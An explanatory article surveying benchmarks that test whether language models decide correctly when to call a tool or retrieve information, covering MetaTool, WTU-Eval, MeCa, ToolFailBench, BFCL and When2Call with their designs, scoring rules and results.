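# Benchmarks that test whether language models know when they need a tool or retrieval

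## What does it mean for a language model to know when it needs a tool?

A large language model learns from its training text and can answer many requests from internal knowledge, meaning whatever it can state or work out without outside help. This knowledge stops at the date the training text ends, contains no private records, and is unreliable for arithmetic with long numbers. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as search engines, calculators, databases and programs that send email. A model with tools can either answer from internal knowledge or call a tool, and either choice can be a mistake. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test queries with a scoring rule, to measure how well models make that choice. Making it well is a separate skill from operating a tool once the model has picked one.

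### One request, from question to answer

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses the example question "what is the weather in Paris?" The developer's application sends the model this question and a list of tools, which here contains only a weather lookup. The list gives a short description of what the tool does and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs it accepts (here, a location). OpenAI's software writes the tool descriptions into the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the user's text, so the model has only text to go on. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the corresponding guide for Claude models, states that the model never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and whatever result comes back.

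The model then either writes an ordinary reply or writes a tool call, a structured request that names the weather lookup and gives "Paris" as the location. The application, not the model, reads the call, performs the lookup and gets a result, say 25 degrees Celsius. It then sends the model a second request containing the tool descriptions, question, call and result, and the model answers that it is 25 degrees in Paris today. If one result is not enough, the model can make another call, and the cycle repeats until it writes a reply with no call in it.

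*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training language models, describes tool use as interleaving. The model generates tokens up to the end of a call, outside software inserts the result into the same sequence, and the model resumes generating. On this description, the "decision" to use a tool is just the model generating the opening tokens of a call instead of an answer. Training has to teach the model to make calls at the right moments, format the inputs correctly, and use the results in its reply, and a model that formats calls well may still make them at the wrong times.

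A developer can also decide for the model whether it calls a tool. OpenAI's interface has one setting that forces at least one call and another that prevents any calls, while the default lets the model decide. Only the default can be used to test the model's judgement. Preventing calls is still useful to researchers because a no-tool run, in which the model must answer alone, shows how well it can answer from its internal knowledge.

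Retrieval means fetching text from a search engine or document store, and it follows the same cycle. The call contains a search phrase instead of a city, and the result is a set of passages instead of a temperature. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists web search among its tools, alongside code execution. A calculator given a valid expression returns one unambiguous number, but a search may return pages that are irrelevant, out of date or wrong, and the model must judge them. Some systems fetch documents for every query before the model writes anything, so the model does not choose whether to retrieve.

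### Needed or not, called or not

A model needs a tool when it cannot answer a query well enough without one. Somebody has to set the threshold for "well enough". *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this threshold explicit by scoring the model's answer in a run without tools and counting a need wherever the score falls below an acceptable level. Some needs hold for every model, since training cannot teach a model today's temperature. Others, such as help with a long multiplication, depend on the model.

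Crossing need with action gives four cases, provided that the tool on offer suits the query.

| | The model calls the tool | The model does not call the tool |
|---|---|---|
| There is a tool need | Correct call | Underuse |
| There is no tool need | Overuse | Correct restraint |

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) sort responses into this same grid in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. The names vary between papers. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) calls underuse "tool bypass" and overuse "over-delegation". The lower right cell is correct only as a decision about the tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Tools Get in the Way* that a model may leave an unneeded tool alone and still fail to answer the question.

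Overuse has a simple formal measure, which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define as follows. Let α be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and let β be the share of those questions on which it nevertheless calls at least one tool when tools are available. The overuse rate is then

O = α · β,

the proportion of all questions on which the model made a call it could have done without. Note that α comes from the model's own performance. A stronger model has more questions on which overuse is possible, so its rate can go up even if its habits stay the same.

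Checking only whether the final answers are right doesn't show whether a model knows when it needs a tool. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models face the same 100 queries. Both need a tool for 40 of them and can answer the other 60 alone, and the tool always supplies the right answer when it is needed. Model A calls the tool every time, and on 6 of the 60 queries it could have answered alone, the tool returns something misleading and the model answers wrongly. Model B never makes a needless call, but it answers 6 of the 40 queries that need a tool from memory and gets them wrong. Both models answer 94 queries correctly, even though they differ greatly in when they call the tool.

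| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls made | 100 | 34 |
| Cases of overuse | 60 | 0 |
| Cases of underuse | 0 | 6 |
| Right answers where there is a tool need | 40 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Right answers where there is no tool need | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Final accuracy | 94% | 94% |

The two models have the same final accuracy, but Model A made the wrong decision about the tool 60 times and Model B 6 times. Model A's errors were unnecessary calls, while Model B's were failures to call the tool when it was needed. By the formula above, Model A's overuse rate is 0.6 × 1, or 60%, and Model B's is zero.

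The tie also depends on the mix of queries. A spoils one in ten of the answers it could have given alone, and B skips 15% of the calls it needs. If those rates stay fixed, A scores 98 and B scores 88 on a set of 80 queries that need the tool and 20 that do not. With the proportions reversed, A scores 92 and B scores 97. The choice of queries therefore determines which model looks better, and a reader can't detect this from final accuracy alone.

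### Responses that are neither a call nor an answer

The grid leaves out two things a sensible assistant often does. One is asking for a missing detail. If a user types only "What's the weather?", the model needs a tool and has a suitable one, but the tool requires a location that the user hasn't given. Anthropic tells developers that its Claude Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while its Sonnet models may guess a value such as New York. A test that counted every failure to call a tool as underuse would mark the model's question as an error and might well give credit for the guess.

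A model may also need to say that no tool fits. A tool is irrelevant when it cannot help to answer the query, as a currency converter cannot help with a train timetable. When every tool on the list is irrelevant, the model should call none of them, and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) counts either an explanation that the tools do not fit or an ordinary text reply as correct. The difference matters to the user, who should get an answer if the model knows enough to give one. Otherwise, the model should admit that it cannot help, because a confident answer would be made up.

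### What the errors cost

Overusing tools slows a model down. Every call adds at least one round trip between the model and outside software, and Anthropic notes that for a light request, this overhead can exceed the work itself. Qian and colleagues gave two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 grade-school mathematics problems that a GPT model could solve without tools. They told the systems to use tools only when necessary, but the systems still took about ten times as long as the model alone. The systems did several unnecessary things, including saving results to files and writing code after they already had the answer, so this figure doesn't measure the delay from a single call.

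Tools can also cost money. Anthropic charges for each web search on top of the usual charge for text. Even an unused tool adds to the bill, because OpenAI charges for tool descriptions as input and Anthropic adds 286 tokens of instructions to any Claude Opus 5.5 request that offers a tool. Tool results also take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, and Lambert warns that search results in particular can fill it quickly.

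A needless call can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *WTU-EVAL* (Ning, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about the weight of a quarter-pounder hamburger. The text supplied with the question indicated that the weight had gone up to 120.5 grams, more than the 113.4 grams of a literal quarter pound. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT called a calculator anyway, gave it the wrong inputs, and took longer to return a wrong answer. This is a single example from an old model, but every tool call adds a step at which a model can make a mistake.

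Underuse costs less money than overuse but can do more damage. A model that skips a necessary call falls back on what it has, and Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *From Knowing to Acting* as an invented or outdated answer. If the request was for an action, such as sending an email, the model can't succeed even by luck without the tool. Underuse is also harder for a user to notice, because an invented share price looks exactly like a real one, while a needless search appears as a delay or a charge on a bill. How to weigh the two errors depends on how much time and money a search takes and how much harm a wrong answer would do, so giving them equal weight in a benchmark is also a judgment about how serious each one is.

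### Three senses of "knows"

Researchers who write that a model "knows" when it needs a tool may mean any of three things.

In the most direct, behavioural sense, a model knows when it needs a tool if it calls the tool when there is a need and refrains when there is none. This is what a user cares about, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the model could be reacting to surface cues. For example, a model that searches whenever a query contains "today" or "latest" would make many correct calls without drawing on any knowledge of its own limits.

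A second sense concerns stated need, which is what the model says when someone asks whether it needs a tool. Li and colleagues obtain it by preventing the model from doing the task and asking which tools the task requires. Stated need may differ from behaviour because, as Cheng and colleagues stress, saying whether it could do something alone and actually doing it are different tasks with different prompts. A model that handles the explicit question well may never address it during ordinary work.

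In the remaining sense, a model knows when it needs a tool if its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a query, carry that information. Researchers can test for this by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations whether a query needs a tool. If the probe succeeds on queries that were not in its training data, the activations carry the information. The title of *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses "know" in this sense. The paper also describes models that use tools by default because they are available, which is consistent with the title because information can be present in the activations without guiding what the model writes next.

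A model's internal signal that it needs a tool, its answer when asked whether it needs one, and its actual tool use can disagree. Suppose a model has to multiply two eight-digit numbers and can use a calculator. A probe might detect the need, and the model might say when asked that it needs the calculator, but it might still write out a wrong product without using it. Whether that model "knows" it needs a tool depends on which of the three is meant, so a benchmark that measures only one can't establish the other two.

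### Where the question came from

One of the two lines of work behind this question asked whether models can predict their own correctness. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". The estimate rose when the researchers gave the model relevant source material, which is roughly what a successful retrieval does. They acknowledged that the estimate might reflect how hard a question is in general instead of what that model knows, and the same doubt applies to tests of tool need.

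The other line of work was about giving models tools. It moved from retrieval and web browsing to systems such as Toolformer, which could use a calculator, a calendar and two search engines, and Gorilla, which was trained on 1,645 programming interfaces. This research "often assumes mandatory tool use", as Ning and colleagues put it. *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) divided tool use into four stages: whether to use a tool, which one to use, what inputs to give it and how to handle the result. The paper compared MetaTool with six earlier projects, of which only API-Bank covered the first stage.

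## How are queries that need tools mixed with queries that do not?

A test in which every query needs a tool cannot detect overuse, because a model that always calls a tool gets full marks. Benchmark designers therefore add queries that a model can answer from internal knowledge. They also decide whether to give the model any tools when it answers, whether it must make a call or only say that it would, and whether to offer tools that do not fit the query. Four benchmarks published between 2023 and 2026 differ in these choices, so their scores do not all measure the same thing.

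### Asking about need with no tools in view

Huang and colleagues built the queries for MetaTool (2023) from descriptions of tools. They collected descriptions of 390 ChatGPT plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services, and asked ChatGPT or GPT-4 what a user who wanted each plugin's help might say. They varied the queries by requesting a mood (happiness, excitement, anger or depression) in some prompts and a keyword or more detail in others. People then removed repetitive queries, queries that named the tool, and arithmetic easy enough to do without a tool. The resulting dataset, ToolE, has 21,127 queries, 497 of which call for two tools.

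Many plugins did the same job, so a question about tomorrow's rain could go to any of several weather plugins, and marking only one correct would have been arbitrary. The researchers merged such plugins and split up those that did several jobs. This left 195 tools, with one correct tool for each single-tool query.

Every query in ToolE calls for a tool, so the researchers took queries that do not need one mainly from existing collections of common-sense questions and general instructions. Two experts labelled the clear cases, such as a request for live information (tool needed) or for a joke (not needed). For harder cases, such as long calculations and summaries of long texts, the researchers gave the query to GPT-4 and labelled it as needing a tool if GPT-4 could not solve it. They ran the others on eight models and labelled a query as needing no tool only if all eight answered it well.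 They discarded queries that only some of the models could answer well.

This gave 515 queries that need a tool and 515 that do not, or 1,030 in total, although *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 1,040. Throwing out the mixed cases allows each query to have the same label for every model. But it also means a model can do well on the remaining queries just by knowing what language models in general can and cannot do.

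In the test, the model receives a query and a prompt that lists four reasons for using a tool: live or external data, special inputs or outputs such as audio files, tasks beyond a language model's abilities, and personalisation. The model replies "yes" or "no" and explains briefly. Because it has no tools to call, the test measures whether the model says it needs a tool, not whether it would use one.

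ChatGPT got 75% of the queries right. The other seven models, all open, scored between 52% and 65%, where random guessing gives 50%. They erred in opposite directions, with Llama2-13b answering "yes" to 6% of the queries that needed a tool and Llama2-7b to 85%. For several models, adding five worked examples to the prompt mainly changed how often they answered "yes". With the examples, Vicuna-13b answered "yes" to 97% of the queries that needed a tool, up from 28%, but also to about 87% of those that did not, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 55%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of queries needing a tool that got a "yes" with the share of "yes" answers that were right, still rose by 26 points. That gain means little, because a model that answers "yes" to every query gets an F1 of 67% on this set.

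Some responses were odd. ChatGPT answered that it needed no tool to set a reminder for a 10 a.m. meeting, because it could set reminders itself. Vicuna answered that it needed a tool to make up a fun maths question for children.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-4-turbo on MetaTool's queries, it scored 84.4% with the four reasons and five examples in the prompt and 61.3% without them. Huang's experts had used the same four reasons to sort the queries, so the longer prompt nearly gives the model the labeling criteria. In another comparison by Li's team, Llama-3-8B scored 72% when the prompt asked for "Yes" or "No" with an explanation, but 52% when it asked for "No" or "Yes", because the model then answered "yes" to nearly every query.

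The other half of MetaTool tests how well models choose a tool. Every query in this half needs a tool, and the model picks from a list. The scores below are the percentage of correct choices without worked examples. The human figures come from 240 questionnaire responses.

| Subtask | Tools on the list | Best model | Average of eight models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | The right tool and the tools most like it | 73 | 57 | 86 |
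| Specific scenarios | A set for one group of users, such as students, or the most popular tools | 80 | 62 | 91 |
| Reliability | Other tools only: the right one is missing | 50 | 9 | 96 |
| Multi-tool | Two right tools among others | 88 | 55 | 66 |

Removing the right tool had by far the largest effect. Huang and colleagues removed both the right tool and the tools most similar to it, and told the model to return "None" if no tool applied. ChatGPT did so half the time, and no other model did so more than 7% of the time. The others picked an unrelated tool or sometimes made one up.

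In MetaTool, Huang's team asked models whether a query needs a tool without showing them a list of tools, so that different lists would not influence the answers. As a result, no part of the benchmark pairs a list of tools with a query that needs none, and it can't detect overuse caused by the presence of the tools.

### The same questions with and without tools

In WTU-Eval, which Ning and colleagues built in 2024, the model has working tools and must decide during the task whether to call one. The researchers sampled questions from eleven existing datasets and labelled each dataset as a whole. Six count as needing tools: three of mathematics problems (calculator), one of Arabic questions about English passages (translator), one of questions about recent news (Bing search) and one of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (Wikipedia search). The other five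 are "general" datasets, which test reading comprehension, common sense and similar skills and need no tool.

Each model answered the questions with and without tools. The comparison shows whether tools help on the tool datasets and how having tools it should not use affects a model on the general datasets. ChatGPT's accuracy on the general questions, in percent, was as follows:

| General dataset | No tools | Tools offered, no worked examples | Tools offered, with worked examples |
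|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 89 | 6 | 76 |
| RACE (school reading tests) | 79 | 30 | 77 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 84 | 39 | 59 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 78 | 12 | 50 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 75 | 28 | 50 |

Without worked examples, offering tools cut ChatGPT's average from 81% to 23%. Its score on BoolQ fell by 83 points, the largest drop in the study. (Ning and his co-authors attribute this drop to Text-Davinci-003, another OpenAI model, in their text, but their table shows it for ChatGPT.) The much weaker Llama 2 models dropped to zero or nearly zero on almost every general dataset.

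Ning and colleagues take these drops in accuracy as evidence that models do not know the limits of their own ability, but some of the drop comes from the scoring rule. On a general question, any tool call counts as an error and ends the trial before the model can answer. For example, one RACE question asks where people often eat a takeaway meal. ChatGPT concluded that the passage didn't contain the answer, tried a Bing search, and was marked wrong. The drop therefore includes tool overuse by definition, and it does not show that search results or calculator outputs made the answers worse.

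Another part of the loss has little to do with deciding whether to use a tool. The models had to write out each step under fixed labels ("Thought", "Action", "Action Input"), and leaving one blank also ended the trial. BoolQ has only two possible answers, so a score of zero is far below guessing and means that trials were ending before the model gave a usable answer. The base version of Llama2-7B is the clearest case, because most of its loss on HellaSwag appeared before it was offered any tools. It scored 54% when it simply answered, and 24% when it had to reason step by step in a set format, with one example and no tools. With tools available and worked examples in the prompt, it scored 20% and called a tool in only 5% of trials.

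On the mathematics problems, some calls went wrong for trivial reasons. One Llama 2 model sent the calculator "143 ice cream sandwiches / 11 nieces". The calculator could not parse this, and the model rephrased the request twice without removing the words. Another model used the calculator to add 2, 11 and 5, received the answer 18, and then repeated the same call until the trial ended.

Worked examples recovered much of the loss on general questions. ChatGPT's average rose back to 62%. Text-Davinci-003 fell from 64% to 11% with tools but no examples, and returned to 62% when examples were added. The comparison is slightly uneven because the prompts with examples offered one tool at a time, while those without offered all four. But the number of tools hardly mattered for ChatGPT on BoolQ, where it still scored between 5% and 11% with a single tool and no examples. ChatGPT probably had not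 understood the procedure, since a short demonstration is unlikely to have taught it that it could answer yes/no questions. One of the demonstrations also included a general question answered without a tool, so the examples showed both the format and the expected decision.

Labelling a whole dataset as needing tools can mislabel individual questions. GSM8K is one of the mathematics datasets labelled this way, but ChatGPT solved 67% of its problems without a tool. It solved 58% when it had a calculator but no worked examples. Most of these questions therefore did not require a tool for that model.

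Ning's team also fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 4,000 examples from general datasets. Its accuracy on three such datasets rose by 14 points on average, and its rate of needless calls fell by 17 points. On PIQA, its calculator use fell from 80% of trials to 6%. However, the training questions never needed a tool and the published results cover only general questions, so the model may simply have learned to avoid tools.

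### Adding tools that do not fit

MetaTool puts queries whose correct tool is missing in a separate subtask, where the correct answer is always "None". MeCa (Meta-Cognitive Tool Assessment) mixes such queries with others. Li and colleagues built it to evaluate a method that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model needs a tool. The main part, MeCa-Tool, has 7,000 queries, and a small part, MeCa-RAG, covers retrieval.

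The researchers built the benchmark in four steps. They collected scenarios from many domains in online text, then used them to design 500 synthetic APIs modelled on real applications. For each query, they drew APIs at random and wrote a user request that needed those APIs, needed no tool, or needed a tool that was not among them. People then reviewed every query to check that it was valid and fitted its intended category. To take an invented example, a scenario about running a small hotel might lead to an API that looks up free rooms by date, and then to a guest's question about a particular weekend. Unlike the work on MetaTool, these steps did not include testing models on the queries without tools, so the labels rest on the writers' intentions and the reviewers' judgment.

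Positive queries need a tool, negative queries do not, and neutral queries need a tool but are given only irrelevant ones. Combining these categories with the number of tools shown and the length of the conversation gives six tasks and fourteen kinds of query, with 500 queries of each kind. The examples in this table are invented.

| Task | Tools shown | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single-turn, 1,000 queries | None | Positive | "Is my 7:40 train to Leeds running late?" |
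| | | Negative | "Write a polite note asking my neighbour to turn the music down." |
| 2: single-turn, 1,500 queries | One | Positive | "Are any double rooms free on 14 May?", with a room-lookup tool |
| | | Negative | "What does 'half board' mean?", with the room-lookup tool |
| | | Neutral | "How much is 300 euros in yen right now?", with the room-lookup tool |
| 3: single-turn, 1,500 queries | Two to five | Positive | "Move my dentist appointment to Friday", with calendar, weather and recipe tools |
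| | | Negative | "Give me three synonyms for 'tired'", with the same tools |
| | | Neutral | "Has my parcel left the depot?", with the same tools |
| 4: multi-turn, 1,000 queries | None | Positive | After a conversation about houseplants, the user asks which nearby garden centres are open now |
| | | Negative | After the same conversation, the user asks why too much water harms roots |
| 5: multi-turn, 1,000 queries | One | Positive | After planning a dinner, the user asks for a table for six, with a restaurant-booking tool |
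| | | Negative | After the same planning, the user asks for a short toast to read out, with the booking tool |
| 6: multi-turn, 1,000 queries | Two to five | Positive | After comparing two phones, the user asks what each costs today, with price, map and translation tools |
| | | Negative | After the same comparison, the user asks for a summary of it, with the same tools |

Li and colleagues list cases in which the required tool is missing when they describe MeCa's multi-turn tasks, but their table of counts contains none. Tasks 5 and 6 have only positive and negative queries, and all 1,000 neutral queries are single-turn. MeCa therefore can't test how a model responds when a conversation moves towards something the model's tools can't do.

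The model also never makes a call in MeCa. It answers "yes" or "no" with a brief explanation, so MeCa, like MetaTool's awareness test, measures whether the model says it needs a tool. Task 2 asks whether the model needs the specific tool on offer. The correct answer is "no" for both negative queries, which need no tool, and neutral queries, which need a different one. As a result, "no" is correct two times in three in Tasks 2 and 3. The score doesn't show whether a model answered "no" because it judged that it could do the job itself or because it judged the tool useless.

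### How unaided models scored on MeCa

Li and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with a short prompt and a long one. The short prompt contained only the instruction and the query, and the long prompt added the four reasons and five examples from MetaTool. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 4,000 tool-use examples written by GPT-4-turbo and tested them again. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions before and after this training, without their activation-reading method.

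| Task | Llama-3-8B, short prompt | Llama-3-8B, long prompt | Mistral-7B, short prompt | Mistral-7B, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 → 80.0 | 70.0 → 69.0 | 63.0 → 64.0 | 54.0 → 68.0 |
| 2 | 80.3 → 61.0 | 62.3 → 53.3 | 55.7 → 53.0 | 42.3 → 52.3 |
| 3 | 78.7 → 68.7 | 54.3 → 59.0 | 67.3 → 73.7 | 55.7 → 58.3 |
| 4 | 50.0 → 77.0 | 66.0 → 74.0 | 70.0 → 77.5 | 60.5 → 92.5 |
| 5 | 54.0 → 78.5 | 70.5 → 71.0 | 76.0 → 82.0 | 73.5 → 87.5 |
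| 6 | 53.5 → 83.0 | 60.5 → 78.5 | 62.5 → 70.5 | 73.0 → 85.0 |

The scores for Tasks 2, 3, 5 and 6 come from 100 queries per category, or 200 to 300 per task, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Many of the gaps are much larger. Before training, Llama-3-8B with the short prompt scored about 80% on Tasks 2 and 3 but only slightly above 50% on the multi-turn tasks.

The long prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 18 points on Task 2 and 24 on Task 3, but raised it by between 5 and 17 points on the other four tasks. A plausible explanation is that all four reasons in the prompt are reasons to use a tool. A neutral query fits them because it calls for live data or something similar, yet the correct reply is "no". Tasks 1, 4, 5 and 6 contain no neutral queries. Mistral-7B's results fit this explanation less well, because the long prompt lowered its score on five of the six tasks, though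 the drops were again largest on Tasks 2 and 3. The prompt's examples may also have contributed, since one marks the question "How's the weather in London right now?" as needing no tool, which contradicts the first reason listed above it.

Fine-tuning raised every multi-turn score, in one case by 32 points. But Llama-3-8B got worse on Task 2 with both prompts and on Task 3 with the short prompt. Li and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuned models transferring poorly to situations unlike their training data. That doesn't explain why the multi-turn scores rose, unless the training data resembled those conversations. Tasks 2 and 3 differ from the others in including irrelevant tools. Training a model to recognise requests that call for a tool may make it less likely to notice when the available tool is the wrong one. This is a guess, because the published scores are totals for each task and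 aren't broken down by category.

### The same tools for both kinds of query

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests models that actually call tools, using 1,000 single-turn tasks divided equally between finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks need a tool and 50 are controls that the model should answer directly. Every task in a field comes with the same nine tools and the same system prompt. In finance, for example, a user might ask for Nvidia's current price-to-earnings ratio, which needs a tool, or ask how dollar-cost averaging works, which doesn't.

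Attaching the same tools to the controls, the queries that need no tool, prevents a model from getting full marks by calling a tool whenever one is available. Using one professional field for both kinds of task also makes them harder to tell apart by subject or style than in WTU-Eval, where they come from different datasets. However, Soni's finance prompt includes an instruction to call a tool for any specific value, and it lists typical wordings, such as "Explain X", for questions to answer from internal knowledge. A model can therefore pass the controls by following these instructions, without recognizing its own limits.

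The tools are mock-ups that return prepared values, which Soni chose to differ from what a model probably remembers. A share-price tool might return $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. A model that skips the call is then very unlikely to guess the right figure, and if a model makes the call but answers from memory, its wrong figure reveals this. After the tool returns its value, the software blocks further calls and the model writes its final answer. This separates the decision to call the tool from the use of its result, and a model can fail in four ways.

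| Failure | Kind of task | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | Tool needed | Makes no valid call |
| Result-Ignore | Tool needed | Makes the call but does not use the returned data |
| Output-Fabrication | Tool needed | Makes the call but adds invented data to the answer |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Control | Calls a tool anyway |

Tool-Skip is roughly underuse, and Unnecessary-Tool-Use is overuse. Result-Ignore and Output-Fabrication happen after a model correctly decides to call a tool, so a benchmark that checks only that decision would miss them. A rule-based program and two language models labelled each response, and the majority label was used. Both judging models were also told to assign Tool-Skip when the tested model called a tool but not the expected one, so the skip rate may count some wrong choices of tool as underuse.

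Soni reports full results for 19 models, and a selection appears below. "Clean use" means that the model called the tool and used its result faithfully. The first four numeric columns are percentages of the tasks that need a tool, and the last is a percentage of the controls.

| Model | Clean use | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Unnecessary-Tool-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
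| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean use, though its lead over the next two models was small enough to be chance. Seventeen of the 19 models made needless calls on fewer than 2% of the controls. Their main failure was skipping the tool, which they did on 12% to 29% of the tasks that needed one, even though the prompt told them not to answer from memory. In WTU-Eval, by contrast, the main worry was overuse. Newer models and a prompt that spells out when not to call a tool may both contribute to this difference, but the results do not show how much each matters.

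The two exceptions were the Llama-3.1 models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B had similar rates of clean use, 65% and 63%, but the Qwen model never made a needless call, while the Llama model made one on 78% of the controls. Soni concludes that avoiding needless calls depends more on a model's family and training than on its size. Llama-3.1 was much better at using results with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, but it still called tools on most of the controls. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as Llama-3.1-70B, answered 98% of the controls correctly, compared with 9% for the Llama model.

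Soni calls the Llama behaviour "Always-Call", which is not quite accurate. Going by the skip rates, Llama-3.1-70B made the expected call on about 76% of the tasks that needed one, close to its 78% on the controls, and the 8B model called tools more often on the controls than on the tasks that needed them. Wrong choices of tool may account for part of this, but whether these two models called a tool seems to have had little to do with whether they needed one.

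The rate of ignoring the tool's result also varied by field. Among the other 17 models, the median was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, as measured by the rule-based program alone. Soni suggests that models' memory of share prices and market values interferes with their use of the returned figures, though some of the prepared values may be easier to recover than others.

Soni left three other runs out of the ranking, one because its output was garbled and two because the models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls on the tasks that needed them. They still began several answers with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by a plausible figure. The software that was supposed to detect mistral-7b's calls may be partly at fault for its result. The glm-4-9b run was a clearer case of underuse.

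## What should a model do when the right tool or a needed detail is missing?

A model that needs a tool can still be right not to call one, either because none of the available tools is relevant or because the user has left out a detail the right tool requires. Many benchmarks check only that the model makes no call in these cases, not what it does instead.

### Making no call is half of a correct response

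*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes what has become the standard test of whether models write correct tool calls. The current version, V4, has 5,106 items, according to *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit. In 1,124 of them (22%), every tool is irrelevant. Of these, 240 are from BFCL's original irrelevance set and 884 are from its "live" set, which comes from real users.

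In one item, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres. The only tool available computes body mass index from a person's weight and height. A model might wrongly call this tool because the question mentions "height". A good response gives the answer, 25 square metres, which the model can calculate without a tool.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out in *When2Call* that BFCL's irrelevance category records only whether the model made a call, so "25 square metres", "50 square metres" and "I have no tool for that" all pass. A wrong area does little harm, but a model that has no timetable tool and makes up a train time would also pass. A model that never calls any tool gets full marks in this category, and only BFCL's other categories would expose it.

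Ross and colleagues tested models from 2024 on the irrelevance category from BFCL's second version. GPT-4o made no call on 84% of the queries, and xLAM 7B, an open model trained specially for tool calls, made none on 80%. Llama 3.1 70B made no call on 37%, and GPT-4-Turbo on 36%. The best scores on the leaderboard were already so high that Ross and colleagues described the category as beginning to saturate. They also thought the category was too easy, because the tools often have nothing to do with the question.

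### Four possible responses

When2Call sorts a model's responses into four types: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, and saying it can't answer. Ross and colleagues built the test from BFCL's live questions, using the language model Mixtral 8x22B to filter and rewrite them.

Mixtral first sorted the questions by how someone could answer them. The researchers then dropped questions that needed only public facts or a calculator, and kept those that needed live information, a database or specialised software. This removes cases like the triangle, where a model can do well without a tool. For the remaining questions, any direct answer counts as made up.

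Each remaining question could then produce up to three test items. The first keeps the original wording, and the correct response is a tool call. For the second, Mixtral read the tool's description and wrote a related question that the tool could not answer, so the correct response is to say that the tool can't answer it. For the third, the researchers picked one of the tool's required inputs, and Mixtral rewrote the question without it, leaving no hint such as "a specific date". The correct response is to ask for the missing input. The researchers did this only for tools with at least two required inputs, because removing the only one leaves a question with almost no detail, such as "What is the current stock price?"

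Ross and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that can search a database of student records but is asked for grades, which the database does not hold. The table adds invented details to this example, in which the tool needs a student number and a school name and returns the student's address and date of enrolment.

| Response | "When did student 4471 at Northfield School enrol?" | "When did student 4471 enrol?" | "What was the chemistry grade of student 4471 at Northfield School?" |
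|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Invents a date | Invents a date | Invents a grade |
| Tool call | Correct | Guesses the school | Fetches a record with no grades in it |
| Follow-up question | Asks for something it has | Correct: asks which school | Asks for a detail that would not help |
| Unable to answer | Refuses a request it could meet | Gives up too early | Correct |

BFCL's irrelevance rule would accept three of the four responses in the last column, including the invented grade. The grades question is also harder than the triangle question. Schools record both grades and enrolment dates, so the model has to read the tool's description closely to see that it covers only one of them.

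The finished test has 3,652 questions. The model should call a tool in 1,295 of them, ask for a missing detail in 1,062 and say that it cannot answer in the other 1,295. The model receives no tools in 258 of the questions.

### How models from 2024 responded

The percentages below come from the full response counts that Ross and colleagues published for several open models, except for those in the last column. That column shows how often a model still chose a tool call when the question came with no tools.

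| Model | Called when it should | Asked when it should | Declined when it should | Chose a call with no tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86.2 | 64.4 | 4.3 | 23 |
| xLAM 7B | 58.4 | 60.3 | 12.7 | 24 |

Llama 3.1 70B called a tool almost regardless of the question. It was right 38% of the time overall, while a program that always called a tool would have been right 35% of the time. The Qwen models were better at detecting missing details, but they hardly ever said that they could not help. When the tool did not fit, Qwen 2.5 7B asked a follow-up question half the time and called the tool a third of the time. A user who answered the follow-up question would be no closer to an answer, because the tool would still not fit. The version with ten times as many parameters did no better on these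 questions.

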